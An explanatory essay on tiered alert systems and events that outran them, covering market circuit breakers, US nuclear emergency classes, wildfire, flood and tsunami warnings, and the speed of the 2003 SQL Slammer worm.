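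The exchanges later introduced price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price. According to NYSE (2015), the band for shares and funds in the most heavily traded class that are priced above $3 is 5% for most of the day and 10% just after the opening and just before the close. Unlike a pause, which begins only after a price has moved, a band can prevent a sale at a penny.

The market-wide ladder took longer to change. A committee set up by the regulators advised replacing the Dow with the S&P 500, revising the percentages, shortening the halts and allowing them to begin later in the day (Justia, 2011). In 2012 the SEC approved new triggers based on the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

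The exchanges also now recalculate the trigger values every day. Before 2012 they converted the percentages into points once a quarter, using the Dow's average for the previous month, so a trigger could drift from its nominal percentage as the market moved.

The revised rules kept a time-of-day rule but changed the hours. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the first two triggers apply from 9:30 am to 3:25 pm. For the last 35 minutes of a normal day, the ladder again becomes a single stop threshold at 20%.

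In another notice (Justia, 2011), regulators asked whether pauses in enough single shares should trigger a market-wide halt. This would have let the ladder respond to widespread trouble that an average partly hides. The exchanges did not adopt the rule, and the market-wide ladder still depends only on the S&P 500.

### Triggers that are too close together

Two other episodes show that putting a second trigger just beyond the first can cause problems, so the flash crash does not prove that lower triggers are always safer.

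The original American triggers, set in 1988, were fixed numbers of points. A 250-point fall in the Dow would halt trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would halt it for two. As share prices rose, these falls became smaller in percentage terms. Regulators raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by that October these were falls of only about 4.5% and 7%.

On 27 October 1997, the Dow reached the lower trigger and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When it resumed, prices fell again and reached the upper trigger. The SEC reviewed the day and then approved much more widely spaced triggers, now set as percentages, at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were meant to fix triggers that had fired too easily, but they were still in force during the flash crash and did not fire when a halt might have helped.

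China introduced a similar ladder at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. The ladder failed on its first day, 4 January. The index hit the 5% trigger at about 1:13 pm, trading resumed at about 1:28, and the index hit the 7% trigger roughly six minutes later.

On 7 January it happened again, much faster. The market opened at 9:30 am and reached the first trigger at about 9:42. Trading resumed at about 9:57, and about two minutes later the market closed for the day. Investors could trade for only about 14 minutes. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

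On both days, the first halt ended before the index reached the second trigger, so neither was an overrun in the strict sense. A trading halt stops price movement, and the dwell time stops with it. But the Chinese ladder left only two percentage points between the first and second triggers. If investors were just as eager to sell when trading resumed, the index could fall that far in minutes.

The Chinese regulator said it also ended the scheme because some investors sold early as prices approached a trigger, which pushed the index towards it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. A trader who might have waited until the afternoon has good reason to sell now if the market is about to close. Reaching the lower tier may make this worse by showing traders that the upper one is close.

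The times fit that explanation. On 7 January the index fell the first five percentage points in about 12 minutes and the next two in only about two minutes of trading, more than twice as fast. The difference was far greater on 4 January, because the first fall took the whole morning and part of the afternoon.

They fit simpler explanations too. A market usually reaches a trigger on a day when people are already selling heavily, and a 15-minute pause doesn't change the bad news. The flash crash shows that selling can accelerate even when no market-wide trigger is close. The E-Mini lost 1.7% in about 15 seconds when the only market-wide halts available required a fall of at least 20%.

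Measuring the magnet effect would require comparing these days with equally bad ones when no trigger was near, which are hard to find. The Chinese and American episodes make the effect plausible but don't show how large it was. The case for leaving more room between triggers doesn't depend on the effect, because ordinary selling can also cross a narrow gap.

### The four halts of March 2020

The American ladder introduced after the flash crash first halted trading in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell to the 7% trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the 13% trigger on any of those days.

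Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 am opening, and on 16 March the index was below the trigger almost as soon as trading began. Measured over weeks, the fall was slower than the flash crash. But these early halts count against the claim, which people sometimes make, that it was slow enough to give the ladder time to work.

The exchanges had warning, because trading before the official opening was much heavier than usual on the four mornings. The SEC reports that investors traded roughly five to nine times as many shares of a large S&P 500 fund before the opening as they had in January, and that the fund's price range was up to ten times as wide.

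Each time NYSE staff saw that a halt was likely, they alerted other exchanges, regulators and the organisations that settle trades, and opened a conference call before the index reached the trigger. The call stayed open until trading in every share had resumed. A lower tier is supposed to prompt this preparation, but the ladder had no official tier below 7%.

The halts went smoothly. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option (contracts to buy or sell at a set price). They annulled around 5,000 option trades that went through after the four halts began. Some futures and related options also traded for a minute after a halt started. All the S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and everything else within 30.

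The effect of the halts is less clear. NYSE concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. The SEC agreed that they did not appear to have done harm, but found the evidence that they had calmed the market "not conclusive". The exchanges had compared trading on the four days with trading in January and on other turbulent days that spring. Neither comparison shows how those four days would have gone without a halt.

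The wider gap between triggers made a practical difference on 16 March, when the S&P 500 ended the day down nearly 12%. The market stayed open because the second trigger was at 13%. If the second trigger had been only two percentage points beyond the first, as in China, the market would have closed once the index had fallen 9%, and investors would have had to wait until the next day to trade.

A task force of exchanges and trading firms, formed in late 2019, recommended no change to the share-market triggers. It found that the S&P 500 futures market used a threshold of 5% while the share market used 7%, and the futures exchanges later raised theirs to 7%. When the SEC made the ladder permanent in 2022, it required the exchanges to test it together and to report on any halt within six months. They must also review the rules after any market fall of 5%, although a fall of that size does not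 halt trading.

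## Nuclear emergencies declared directly at the highest class

The emergency rules for American nuclear plants were written in the expectation that some accidents would begin near the top of the alert ladder. Operators may declare the highest class first, and the NRC requires them to practise for accidents that develop quickly. No American plant has ever had to declare the highest class first in a real emergency.

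### What each class sets in motion

The table follows revision 6 (2012) of NEI 99-01, the Nuclear Energy Institute's classification guide, except that the dose column reflects a later change to the lowest class. The doses are for the whole body, at or beyond a chosen point, normally the edge of the site.

| Class | Typical situation | What it sets in motion | Dose trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be getting worse, but nobody offsite needs to respond | Operating staff get ready and notify the authorities | none |
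| Alert | Safety is, or may be, substantially worse | Emergency staff become available | 10 millirem |
| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Staff fill the emergency centres, monitoring teams go out and evacuation staff take up their posts | 100 millirem |
| General Emergency | The core is melting or badly damaged, or soon will be, and containment may fail | Authorities start the planned measures to protect the public | 1,000 millirem |

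The average American receives roughly 620 millirem a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. The General Emergency trigger is at the lower end of the dose range in which the Environmental Protection Agency advises officials to protect the public, for example by evacuation. The other two dose triggers are a tenth and a hundredth of the General Emergency trigger.

### How operators choose a class

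With only the dose triggers, operators would often have to wait for a release. The guide therefore also has triggers based on the three barriers that hold radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant system, and the containment building. Under the sixth revision, operators declare an Alert if either the cladding or the coolant system is lost or threatened. They declare a Site Area Emergency if any two of the three barriers are lost or threatened, and a General Emergency if two are lost and the third is at least threatened.

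One fault can breach two barriers, so barrier failures don't follow a steady progression. In a pressurised-water reactor, thousands of thin tubes separate the reactor's coolant from steam pipes that lead out of the containment building. If a tube bursts, coolant escapes from its system and can bypass containment. If the fuel is already damaged, the plant may then qualify for a General Emergency, whatever class it was in a minute earlier.

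Other triggers are events, such as an earthquake, a toxic gas leak or an armed attack. An attack on the plant owner's land is an Alert, and an attack inside the plant's protected area is a Site Area Emergency. If attackers are first noticed inside the protected area, the plant goes directly to a Site Area Emergency. The attack becomes a General Emergency if the plant loses a key safety function, such as the ability to cool the core.

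Operators declare the highest class that any trigger supports, so they do not have to declare a lower class first. Triggers for a lower class do not combine into a higher one, so two separate Alert conditions still justify only an Alert.

The emergency director can also declare a class before the plant meets its trigger. If the director judges that the plant is about to meet a trigger, the Institute instructs the director to classify the event as if it already had. The Institute considers this especially important at the higher classes, because it leaves more time to protect the public. If a trigger requires a condition to last 15 minutes, the director should declare the class as soon as it is clear the condition will last that long.

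This lets the plant reduce overruns without faster instruments or staff, but the plant will occasionally declare an emergency for an accident that never reaches the trigger. At the General Emergency class, that could mean evacuating people unnecessarily.

### What the seventh revision changed

The NRC endorsed the guide's seventh revision on 25 September 2025, a year after the Institute finished it. The endorsement is in the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2025), which lists methods the NRC accepts. Plants generally do not have to follow that list, so the endorsement did not move every plant to the new version.

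NEI (2024) kept the three dose triggers but removed the one below them, which classed a release at twice the permitted limit for an hour as an Unusual Event. It removed that trigger because a plant can deal with such a release without activating its emergency plan. The lowest trigger for a release is now the Alert at 10 millirem, so release emergencies now normally enter the scale directly at Alert.

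NEI removed another trigger because it was too slow. Plants could previously declare an Alert based on a liquid sample, but staff would usually have to collect the sample in the field and analyse it in a laboratory, which might take several hours. NEI judged that a release strong enough to matter would already have met another trigger, so the plant would lose little.

The seventh revision also stopped using a plant's coping time, the length of time it can cope without alternating-current power, in the trigger for a blackout. Under the sixth revision, a plant could use that time to separate a Site Area Emergency from a General Emergency, with the aim of giving state and local officials as much time as possible.

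### How quickly a dose could outrun the response

Each dose trigger is ten times the one below it, so the dwell time between them is 3.32 times the dose's doubling time. A plant has up to 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. If it takes the full half hour and the projected dose doubles every nine minutes, the dose rises tenfold in that time, and the authorities hear about a Site Area Emergency just as the plant reaches the trigger for a General Emergency.

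Evacuation support takes longer to put in place. As an example, the NRC says a plant and its local authorities might agree on a period of one hour from notification of a General Emergency. Allowing the same hour after notification of a Site Area Emergency gives the following limits.

| Step after the dose reaches 100 millirem | Time since the crossing | Shortest doubling time that allows the step to finish before 1,000 millirem |
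|---|---|---|
| Plant declares a Site Area Emergency | 15 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Plant notifies the authorities | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Evacuation support is in place | 90 minutes | 27 minutes |

At a doubling time of 15 minutes, the paperwork would be on time and the traffic police would not.

The table uses the longest times allowed, and a practised crew can be much quicker. But the table leaves out the time to calculate the dose. If that also takes 15 minutes, the shortest doubling time for notifying the authorities rises from 9 minutes to about 14.

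A real release might not double steadily. The dose triggers are also mostly a backstop, because operators should normally be able to declare a General Emergency from the state of the plant before any release begins. The outcome then depends on whether they declare it before the barriers fail, and no single doubling time describes that timing.

### When a General Emergency is the first notice

In 2011, Supplement 3 to the NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* revised the agency's advice on protecting the public. In an ordinary General Emergency, everyone within two miles of the plant leaves at once. People two to five miles downwind stay indoors, and everyone else in the ten-mile planning zone follows the news and prepares to leave. If the danger persists, the downwind group leaves once the inner group has had time to get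 out.

That sequence needs people to direct traffic, drive buses and open reception centres, and they take up their posts during a Site Area Emergency. Local authorities at many sites also use that class to sound sirens, close schools and parks, and prepare hospitals and care homes for a possible evacuation. Direct entry to a General Emergency removes this preparation time.

The NRC's instructions cover General Emergencies declared before evacuation support is ready. This can happen through direct entry, when the General Emergency is the first notice, or through overrun, when the plant moves up from a lower class before preparations are complete. In both cases, people within two miles, and up to five miles downwind, shelter indoors instead of leaving. The plant recommends evacuation when the agreed time has passed.

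Sheltering works as a fallback because people can do it without waiting for a bus or a police officer. They close the windows, turn off the heating or air conditioning and listen for instructions. Sheltering protects them less well than leaving in good time would have, which is one disadvantage of skipping the lower class.

People who need help to evacuate lose more than others when a Site Area Emergency is skipped. In a telephone survey for the NRC, about 6% of residents near plants had a disability or another need for help and did not live in an institution. Fewer than a third of them had registered with the local authorities. Finding and collecting the unregistered residents takes time that a Site Area Emergency might have provided.

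Skipping the Site Area Emergency makes an evacuation slower and less orderly but still possible, and the effect varies with the site. Many plants have few people living within two miles, and the NRC accepts that a lack of traffic control there may not matter. Its review of evacuations found that local authorities often carry them out successfully without an approved plan, and that people are seldom injured.

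The NRC also shortens the response by having plants and local authorities agree beforehand on what to recommend in each situation. In a General Emergency, the shift staff issue the recommendation without first consulting anyone outside the plant. Local officials receive it with the first call and still decide whether to act on it.

### Accidents with a release in about an hour

The NRC has separate instructions for the fastest accidents. It defines a *rapidly progressing severe incident* as a General Emergency in which the plant can no longer cool the core and containment has quickly failed or the release has bypassed it. The planning case is a large release about an hour after the incident starts.

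NRC staff ran calculations to work out what people should do, and published them in 2010 as the third volume of a review, NUREG/CR-6953. They modelled releases of different sizes and timings at sites with different population densities. In some runs people left immediately, and in others they sheltered first for various lengths of time. The staff also varied the traffic speed and weather, and compared the average harm within two miles, from two to five miles, and from five to ten.

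Traffic speed and how long people sheltered made the most difference. Evacuation was the best choice where 90% of the people in the whole ten-mile zone could leave in less than about three hours. At slower sites, the best choice depended on distance.

| Distance from the plant | Time for 90% of people to leave | Best first action at slower sites |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 miles | 2 hours or less | leave at once |
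| Up to 2 miles | more than 2 hours | take shelter |
| 2 to 5 miles | 3 hours or less | leave at once |
| 2 to 5 miles | more than 3 hours | take shelter |
| 5 to 10 miles | any | take shelter, then leave when it is safe |

The staff used 90% because the last tenth of the population takes disproportionately long to leave. Planning around the slowest households would keep the others indoors when most of them could have escaped.

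These results are averages that compare one action with another, and they do not predict how many people an accident would harm. The NRC warns that heavy rain, still air or a temperature inversion, which traps air near the ground, can make evacuation the better choice where its table lists shelter. A plant may do its own analysis and use different limits. The NRC's advice is also not entirely consistent, because in its notes for plants it recommends shelter for the five-to-ten-mile downwind area in every case, although the calculations favoured evacuation at sites where people can leave quickly.

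Under the definition, operators who cannot immediately confirm that containment has failed must assume that it hasn't and follow the ordinary instructions. At a site where the inner two miles take four hours to empty, those instructions would send people onto the road when the calculations support keeping them indoors. Assuming that containment had failed would also do harm, since it would keep people near a plant whose containment was still holding. This early judgement about containment matters more the faster the accident develops.

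### Drills that start near the top

Appendix E to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires plants to vary their emergency exercises. In every eight-year cycle, staff must get the chance to practise for an accident that is first classified as a Site Area Emergency or General Emergency, or that escalates rapidly to one of them. An exercise can therefore satisfy the rule without starting at General Emergency, the highest class.

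The same cycle must include scenarios for an attack on the plant and for an accident with little or no release. An NRC email published by NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, says every emergency team should get a chance to build its skills on the prescribed scenarios.

The NRC introduced the requirement alongside other changes in its *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011). It was worried about what it calls preconditioning. Exercises had tended to climb the ladder one class at a time and end in a large release, so experienced staff could guess what was coming. They might send out a team or prepare a recommendation because that was usually the next step in an exercise, without any evidence from the plant. In a real accident that began at a high class, the same habits could leave them waiting for steps that would not happen.

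A drill can test whether staff can respond without an earlier, lower-level alert. It is weaker evidence about how the public would respond, because people do not normally evacuate during a drill.

In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with planning zones fitted to each design. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials said in March they were on target to finish the wider overhaul of the rules by 23 November.

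### The record so far

In the United States, direct entry at the highest class has so far existed only in rules and drills. No commercial plant there has declared a General Emergency since the four classes came into use in 1980. Plants have declared some Site Area Emergencies, and the NRC's review found that none required precautionary measures for the public.

One of those entered the Site Area Emergency class directly. In March 1990, a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia hit a support for a power line and cut the supply to a reactor that was shut down for refuelling. A backup generator started and then stopped. About 20 minutes after the power failed, the plant declared a Site Area Emergency. Operators restored the power 16 minutes later, which left little time for anyone outside the plant to respond, and the plant then moved down to an Alert.

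The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania predates the present emergency classes, but the plant had its own classes of site emergency and general emergency. The accident began at about 4 am on 28 March 1979. The plant declared a site emergency at 6:56 and a general emergency at 7:24. The 28-minute gap between the declarations is slightly shorter than the half hour that today's rules allow for one declaration and one notification.

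The lower declaration came late because the operators had misunderstood the accident. A valve had stuck open and drained coolant for more than two hours, while the operators, who believed the system was too full, cut back the emergency water. An earlier diagnosis could have saved hours, while faster telephone calls would have saved minutes, so those 28 minutes do not show that the accident outran the ladder.

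In March 2011, Japan's alert ladder had two main steps for Tokyo Electric Power, the operator of the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant: a notification of a serious event and a report of a nuclear emergency. The largest tsunami waves arrived at about 3:36 pm. The company made the notification at 3:42, after the plant lost its alternating-current power. At 4:36 the company judged that the situation had reached the emergency step, because it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors.

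The company therefore went through both steps in an hour. The government took longer, declaring a nuclear emergency at 7:03 pm. The prefecture ordered the first evacuation, within two kilometres, at 8:50, and national leaders extended it to three kilometres about half an hour later. Most of the delay between the tsunami and the first evacuation order came after the company had reported the highest level.

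A similar accident in the United States could be declared directly at the highest class, General Emergency. Under the sixth revision of NEI 99-01, written after Fukushima, a plant meets the criteria for that class if it loses both alternating-current power and essential battery power for 15 minutes. The tsunami knocked out both at Fukushima's Unit 1.

A reactor can also go from operation to catastrophe too quickly for any intermediate class, as at Chernobyl in April 1986, when a power surge destroyed the reactor within seconds. Soviet authorities still had plenty of time to use a high alert, but they did not begin evacuating the neighbouring city of Pripyat until about 36 hours later.

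### The automatic trip beside the ladder

A reactor can trip automatically before anyone declares an emergency class or notifies the county. When power, pressure or another measurement passes a set limit, the protection system drops or drives the control rods into the core, stopping the chain reaction within seconds.

Most trips are not emergencies, and the plant reports them to the NRC without declaring an emergency class. A failed trip does fall under the emergency classes, because the reactor may still be producing far more heat than the emergency systems can remove. If the automatic trip fails and an operator then shuts the reactor down by hand, the sixth revision still requires a declaration, even though the danger may have passed before anyone can finish classifying the event.

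If the reactor cannot be shut down and there are problems with cooling, the seventh revision classifies the event as a Site Area Emergency. The exact trigger for boiling-water reactors is still under discussion. Young (2026) raised a query about it on the industry's behalf in June, in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*.

A reactor still needs cooling after a successful trip because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, about 6% of full power immediately after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later. In a large reactor, 1% is tens of megawatts, enough to boil away the coolant if the pumps stop. The trip gives the people called in under the alert ladder more time to keep water on the core or move the public away.

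At Three Mile Island, the trip system shut down the reactor about eight seconds after the first pumps failed. When the fuel began to overheat and break up roughly two hours later, plant staff had still not declared an emergency of any class.

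## Fires, floods, tsunamis and a computer worm that overtook staged warnings

Instruments in one control room show nuclear operators most of the conditions they have to classify. Officials who warn the public about fires, floods and tsunamis depend on scattered gauges, radar and radio calls, and then have to reach people who may be asleep. The table compares six events, with all times local.

| Event | Tiers, lowest first | Speed of the hazard | When each tier came | What followed |
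|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday Farm fire, Oregon, September 2020 | Ready, set, go | Gusts of 50 to 60 mph across the state | "Go" came first for the nearest residents | Most residents escaped; one person died |
| Eaton fire, west Altadena, January 2025 | Be alert, warning, order | Winds of 65 mph in Altadena | Order at 3:25 am, with no earlier tier | 18 of the fire's 19 deaths were in this area |
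| Guadalupe River, Texas, July 2025 | Watch, warning, emergency | 22-foot rise in two hours | 1:18 pm, then 1:14 am and 4:03 am | At least 106 deaths in Kerr County |
| Tsunami, Japan, March 2011 | Advisory, warning, major warning | Large waves in about half an hour on the nearest coasts | Major warning first, three minutes after the earthquake | More than 18,000 people dead or missing |
| Earthquake off northern California, December 2024 | Watch, advisory, warning | No damaging wave | Warning first, about five minutes after the earthquake | Cancelled about an hour later |
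| SQL Slammer worm, January 2003 | No shared ladder | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Many sites began filtering within an hour | Over 90% of vulnerable machines infected in ten minutes |

### Wildfires in which the first notice was to leave

Many American fire and sheriff's departments use three evacuation levels. At Level 1, "ready", residents pack and follow the news. At Level 2, "set", they prepare to leave at a moment's notice, and at Level 3, "go", they leave immediately. California calls Level 2 an evacuation warning and Level 3 an evacuation order.

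In September 2020, high winds drove fires across more than a million acres of Oregon. According to *2020 Oregon Wildfire Spotlight*, about 500,000 people were under one of the three alert levels and more than 40,000 had to leave home, so roughly eleven in twelve people under a notice did not have to leave. If officials could only have issued an order to go, they would have had to leave most of these people uninformed or send them onto roads that others needed.

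Some places went straight to Level 3. On the evening of 7 September, a fire broke out near the Holiday Farm RV park in the McKenzie River valley, and the sheriff's first notice told the people nearest to it to go. The rules intend this kind of direct entry, since a new fire next to a village leaves no time for earlier warnings. Residents didn't get the time those warnings would have given them to pack and arrange lifts, and hundreds of homes burned, but most people got out.

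West Altadena, in the foothills near Los Angeles, also received an order without an earlier warning, but for a different reason. Los Angeles County commissioned the main official review, *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), from the consulting firm McChrystal Group, and published an extract that gives the sequence of alerts. At 6:48 pm on 7 January 2025, the county's emergency office told people in 12 zones, including Altadena east of Lake Avenue, to be alert. The first orders followed at 7:26 pm, and by 10:30 pm the office had sent orders or warnings to 27 more zones. It sent nothing to the area west of Lake Avenue until 3:25 am, when it sent the order.

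The review lists no earlier warning for west Altadena. The Los Angeles Times, reporting on a separate timeline from the Fire Safety Research Institute, confirms that the area never received an evacuation warning. The record resembles Oregon's, but there had been several signs that the fire was heading west.

| Sign | Time | Interval before or after the 3:25 am order |
|---|---|---|
| Fire spreads west of its origin | 9:30 pm | almost 6 hours before |
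| Callers report fire west of Lake Avenue | 10:50 pm | about 4½ hours before |
| First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue | 12:55 am | 2½ hours before |
| Field crew radios that the front is moving west | 2:18 am | 67 minutes before |
| Commanders ask for new alerts | about 3:00 am | 25 minutes before |
| Main fire front crosses Lake Avenue | about 5:13 am | 108 minutes after |

Officials and their critics disagree mainly about which of these events should have been the trigger. According to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), investigators hired by the department concluded that commanders had not delayed the order. They counted from the radio call at 2:18 am and noted that the order went out before the front arrived. But strong winds were throwing embers far ahead of the front, and embers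 can also burn down houses. If the trigger should have been the first confirmed building fire, the order was two and a half hours late.

Some of the early reports are weaker evidence than others. None of the addresses in the 911 calls from 10:50 pm onwards appears in the state's damage records. Field staff remembered urging commanders shortly before midnight to evacuate the Altadena foothills, but an amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) says text messages from that time do not confirm this and named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. This weakens the claim that commanders ignored advice, but it does not change the fact that a building was on fire at 12:55 am.

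The failure in West Altadena was therefore mostly a missed trigger. The wind had grounded all aircraft by 6:45 pm, and LAist reports that investigators found commanders were "blind" to the fire's movements. A single threshold for ordering people out would have relied on the same missing information and faced the same delay in sending the message, which Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* puts at 20 to 30 minutes.

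A lower tier could have helped if its trigger had not depended on someone seeing the fire. The fire department has since adopted a policy of warning zones that border an evacuated one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026). Under that policy, west Altadena would probably have been warned hours before its evacuation order. The same article reports that two zones did not receive orders until 5:43 am, half an hour after the front began to cross Lake Avenue. Those orders look late even by the fire department's preferred measure.

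Many zones may have skipped the warning that night. McChrystal Group counted 58 warnings and 100 orders for the Eaton fire, compared with 32 warnings and 19 orders for the Palisades fire, which burned at the same time on the other side of Los Angeles. If no zone received the same notice twice, at least 42 zones near the Eaton fire went straight to an order. The count may include repeats, so the true number could be lower.

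An order also had to reach people and persuade them. Many older residents were not following alerts, power cuts had darkened the streets, and the phrase "The fire is moving east" was spreading on social media. The Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) blames outdated alert policies and a shortage of resources. State inquiries were still open when Los Angeles County last updated its *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

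### A flood that climbed the ladder in order

The US National Weather Service issues a flood *watch* when flooding is possible and a *warning* when it is happening or about to happen. It issues a *flash flood emergency*, the highest tier, when there is a severe threat to life. On the Guadalupe River in July 2025, forecasters issued all three in order, but more than a hundred people died.

The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that forecasters issued a flood watch at 1:18 pm on 3 July and predicted up to 7 inches of rain in places. As much as 12 inches fell. Kerr County Lead (2026) reports that a forecaster noticed storms merging over central Kerr County at 12:56 am on 4 July, and that the weather service sent a warning to phones 18 minutes later. Forecasters reacted quickly, and the warning came before the worst of the rise.

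The water near Hunt was at 11 feet at 3:19 am, when the weather service issued its first warning for the river itself, according to California Insider. The Watchers' *Multiple fatalities reported as historic floods strike Kerrville, Texas* (2025) gives a level of 28.21 feet at 4:30 am. These are early figures, but they imply that the river rose about a foot every four minutes. ABC13 reports that the weather service strengthened its warning at 3:35 am, telling people to move to higher ground immediately. The river had probably risen another seven feet by 4:03 am, when the service declared an emergency.

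Anyone near the river at Hunt who waited for the top tier therefore had little time left. The first warning gave them much longer, though perhaps less than the weather service believes. Style Magazine's *What happened in the hours before, during and after a catastrophic deluge* reports that the service claims lead times of more than three hours. This fits WeatherNation's *Timeline*, in which the sheriff's office reported flooding at 4:35 am, over three hours after the warning. But the river had been rising for well over an hour by then. Counting from the warning to the 11-foot reading gives about two hours, which is still enough time to walk uphill.

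Most of the failure was in getting the warning to people in danger and getting them to act on it. The warning came at 1:14 am on a holiday weekend, when many visitors were asleep in cabins and campsites. One camp counsellor later recalled thinking the storm was an ordinary thunderstorm. Kerr County's emergency coordinator was at home sick. The warning was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020, and none of the previous eight had led to mass casualties, so people who remembered them may have seen little reason to get up.

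The county's own message was also late. According to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025), the county sent a phone alert about flooding in Hunt at 5:02 am, nearly four hours after the weather service's first warning. People generally had to sign up for these alerts, and it is unclear how many received this one. It came too late to help Hunt much. But the river was only starting to rise quickly in Kerrville, about 13 miles downstream, so an alert about Kerrville at that time could still have helped.

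Replacing the ladder with a single threshold would not have solved this. A threshold at the emergency tier would have removed the warning that gave people the most time, while one at the first warning would have triggered nine evacuations in about five and a half years. That might be too many for a whole county, but a camp on low ground could reasonably accept nine interrupted nights. Its staff would still need a reliable way to hear the warning and a rule requiring them to act on it.

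The flood also cut off access to the river gauge at Hunt. On the morning of the flood, the US Geological Survey's *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TX) Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025) listed it as the only gauge not reporting. CBS News gives a preliminary peak there of 37.52 feet. A threshold that relied on this gauge alone could have failed during the flood.

### Tsunamis and the rule of starting at the top

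An earthquake close to shore can send a tsunami to the nearest beach before anyone has measured it. In open water, a tsunami travels at √(*g* × depth), where *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. In water 1,000 metres deep, that is about 99 metres per second, or 100 kilometres in about 17 minutes. Seismometers can give the earthquake's rough location and magnitude within a few minutes, but tide gauges and deep-ocean sensors record the wave only when it reaches them, and by then it may already be ashore elsewhere.

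Warning centres start with a high tier for coasts near a large undersea earthquake, based on the earthquake's size and location. They downgrade or cancel the warning if sea-level gauges show only a small wave. Distant coasts can start at a lower tier. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula in July 2025, Hawaii was placed under a watch, then under a warning hours before the first waves arrived.

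A warning can be at the correct tier and still include a misleading number, as happened in Japan in March 2011. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its highest warning for the three worst-hit prefectures three minutes after the earthquake. Its initial magnitude estimate was 7.9, but the earthquake was a 9.0, which releases about 45 times as much energy. The agency forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. It raised those figures about 25 minutes later and again at about 3:30 pm, but some residents had lost power and never heard the updates. Anyone behind a high sea wall could have taken the first forecast as a reason to stay.

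The agency changed its rules in 2013. When an earthquake is too large to measure quickly, the agency now assumes the largest earthquake the area is thought capable of producing and describes the expected waves only as "huge" or "high". People still get the top-tier warning within minutes, without a height estimate that is likely to be too low.

Going straight to a warning causes more false alarms. On 5 December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off northern California at 10:44 am. About five minutes later, the US National Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for a long stretch of coast where around 5 million people live. The fault had moved mostly sideways, which displaces little water, and the centre cancelled the warning at 11:54 am. It had expected waves to reach the coast nearest the earthquake within about half an hour, but not to reach San Francisco until a little after noon.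 A lower tier could have been enough for San Francisco while the centre waited for readings from gauges further north.

The case for the top-first rule depends on the chance of a dangerous wave, the cost of an unnecessary evacuation (*C*) and the losses that a timely evacuation would prevent in a real tsunami (*B*). Evacuating at once is better than staying put if the chance of a dangerous wave is greater than *C*/*B*. By a commonly cited estimate, an unnecessary evacuation of Hawaii's coasts in 1986 cost more than $30 million. At roughly that cost, an evacuation that would prevent $3 billion in losses is worth ordering if the chance is above about 1%. This calculation leaves out the harm done when people respond more slowly to the next warning because the last one was a false alarm. When the wave is hours away, officials can also wait for a gauge reading before deciding.

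People who live by the sea can also use a single threshold of their own, going to high ground if they feel long or strong shaking, without waiting for an official warning. In 2011, many schoolchildren in the Japanese city of Kamaishi did this, and nearly all of the city's almost 3,000 pupils survived. The rule is fast because the people in danger feel the signal themselves. But it depends on that one signal. In 1896, an earthquake off the same coast caused only mild shaking, and the tsunami that followed killed about 22,000 people.

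### A worm that outran every human response

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. The SQL Slammer worm attacked computers running Microsoft's database software. It began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, about six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates the worm's speed from monitors on several networks, including one in Wisconsin that logged all traffic to unused addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second to random addresses. A copy fitted into a single packet of data, so the worm could try the next address without waiting for a reply.

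The internet had no shared alert ladder. If it had used one with triggers at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 infected machines, each tier would have lasted about 28 seconds by the dwell-time formula. At its initial pace, the worm would have passed all three triggers within two minutes of infecting the first machine. It slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the networks, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 infected machines.

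Within an hour, many network administrators had blocked the type of traffic that carried the worm, which was quick by human standards. The block was unusually easy to impose because few people needed that traffic for anything else. It relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. If the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, administrators might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

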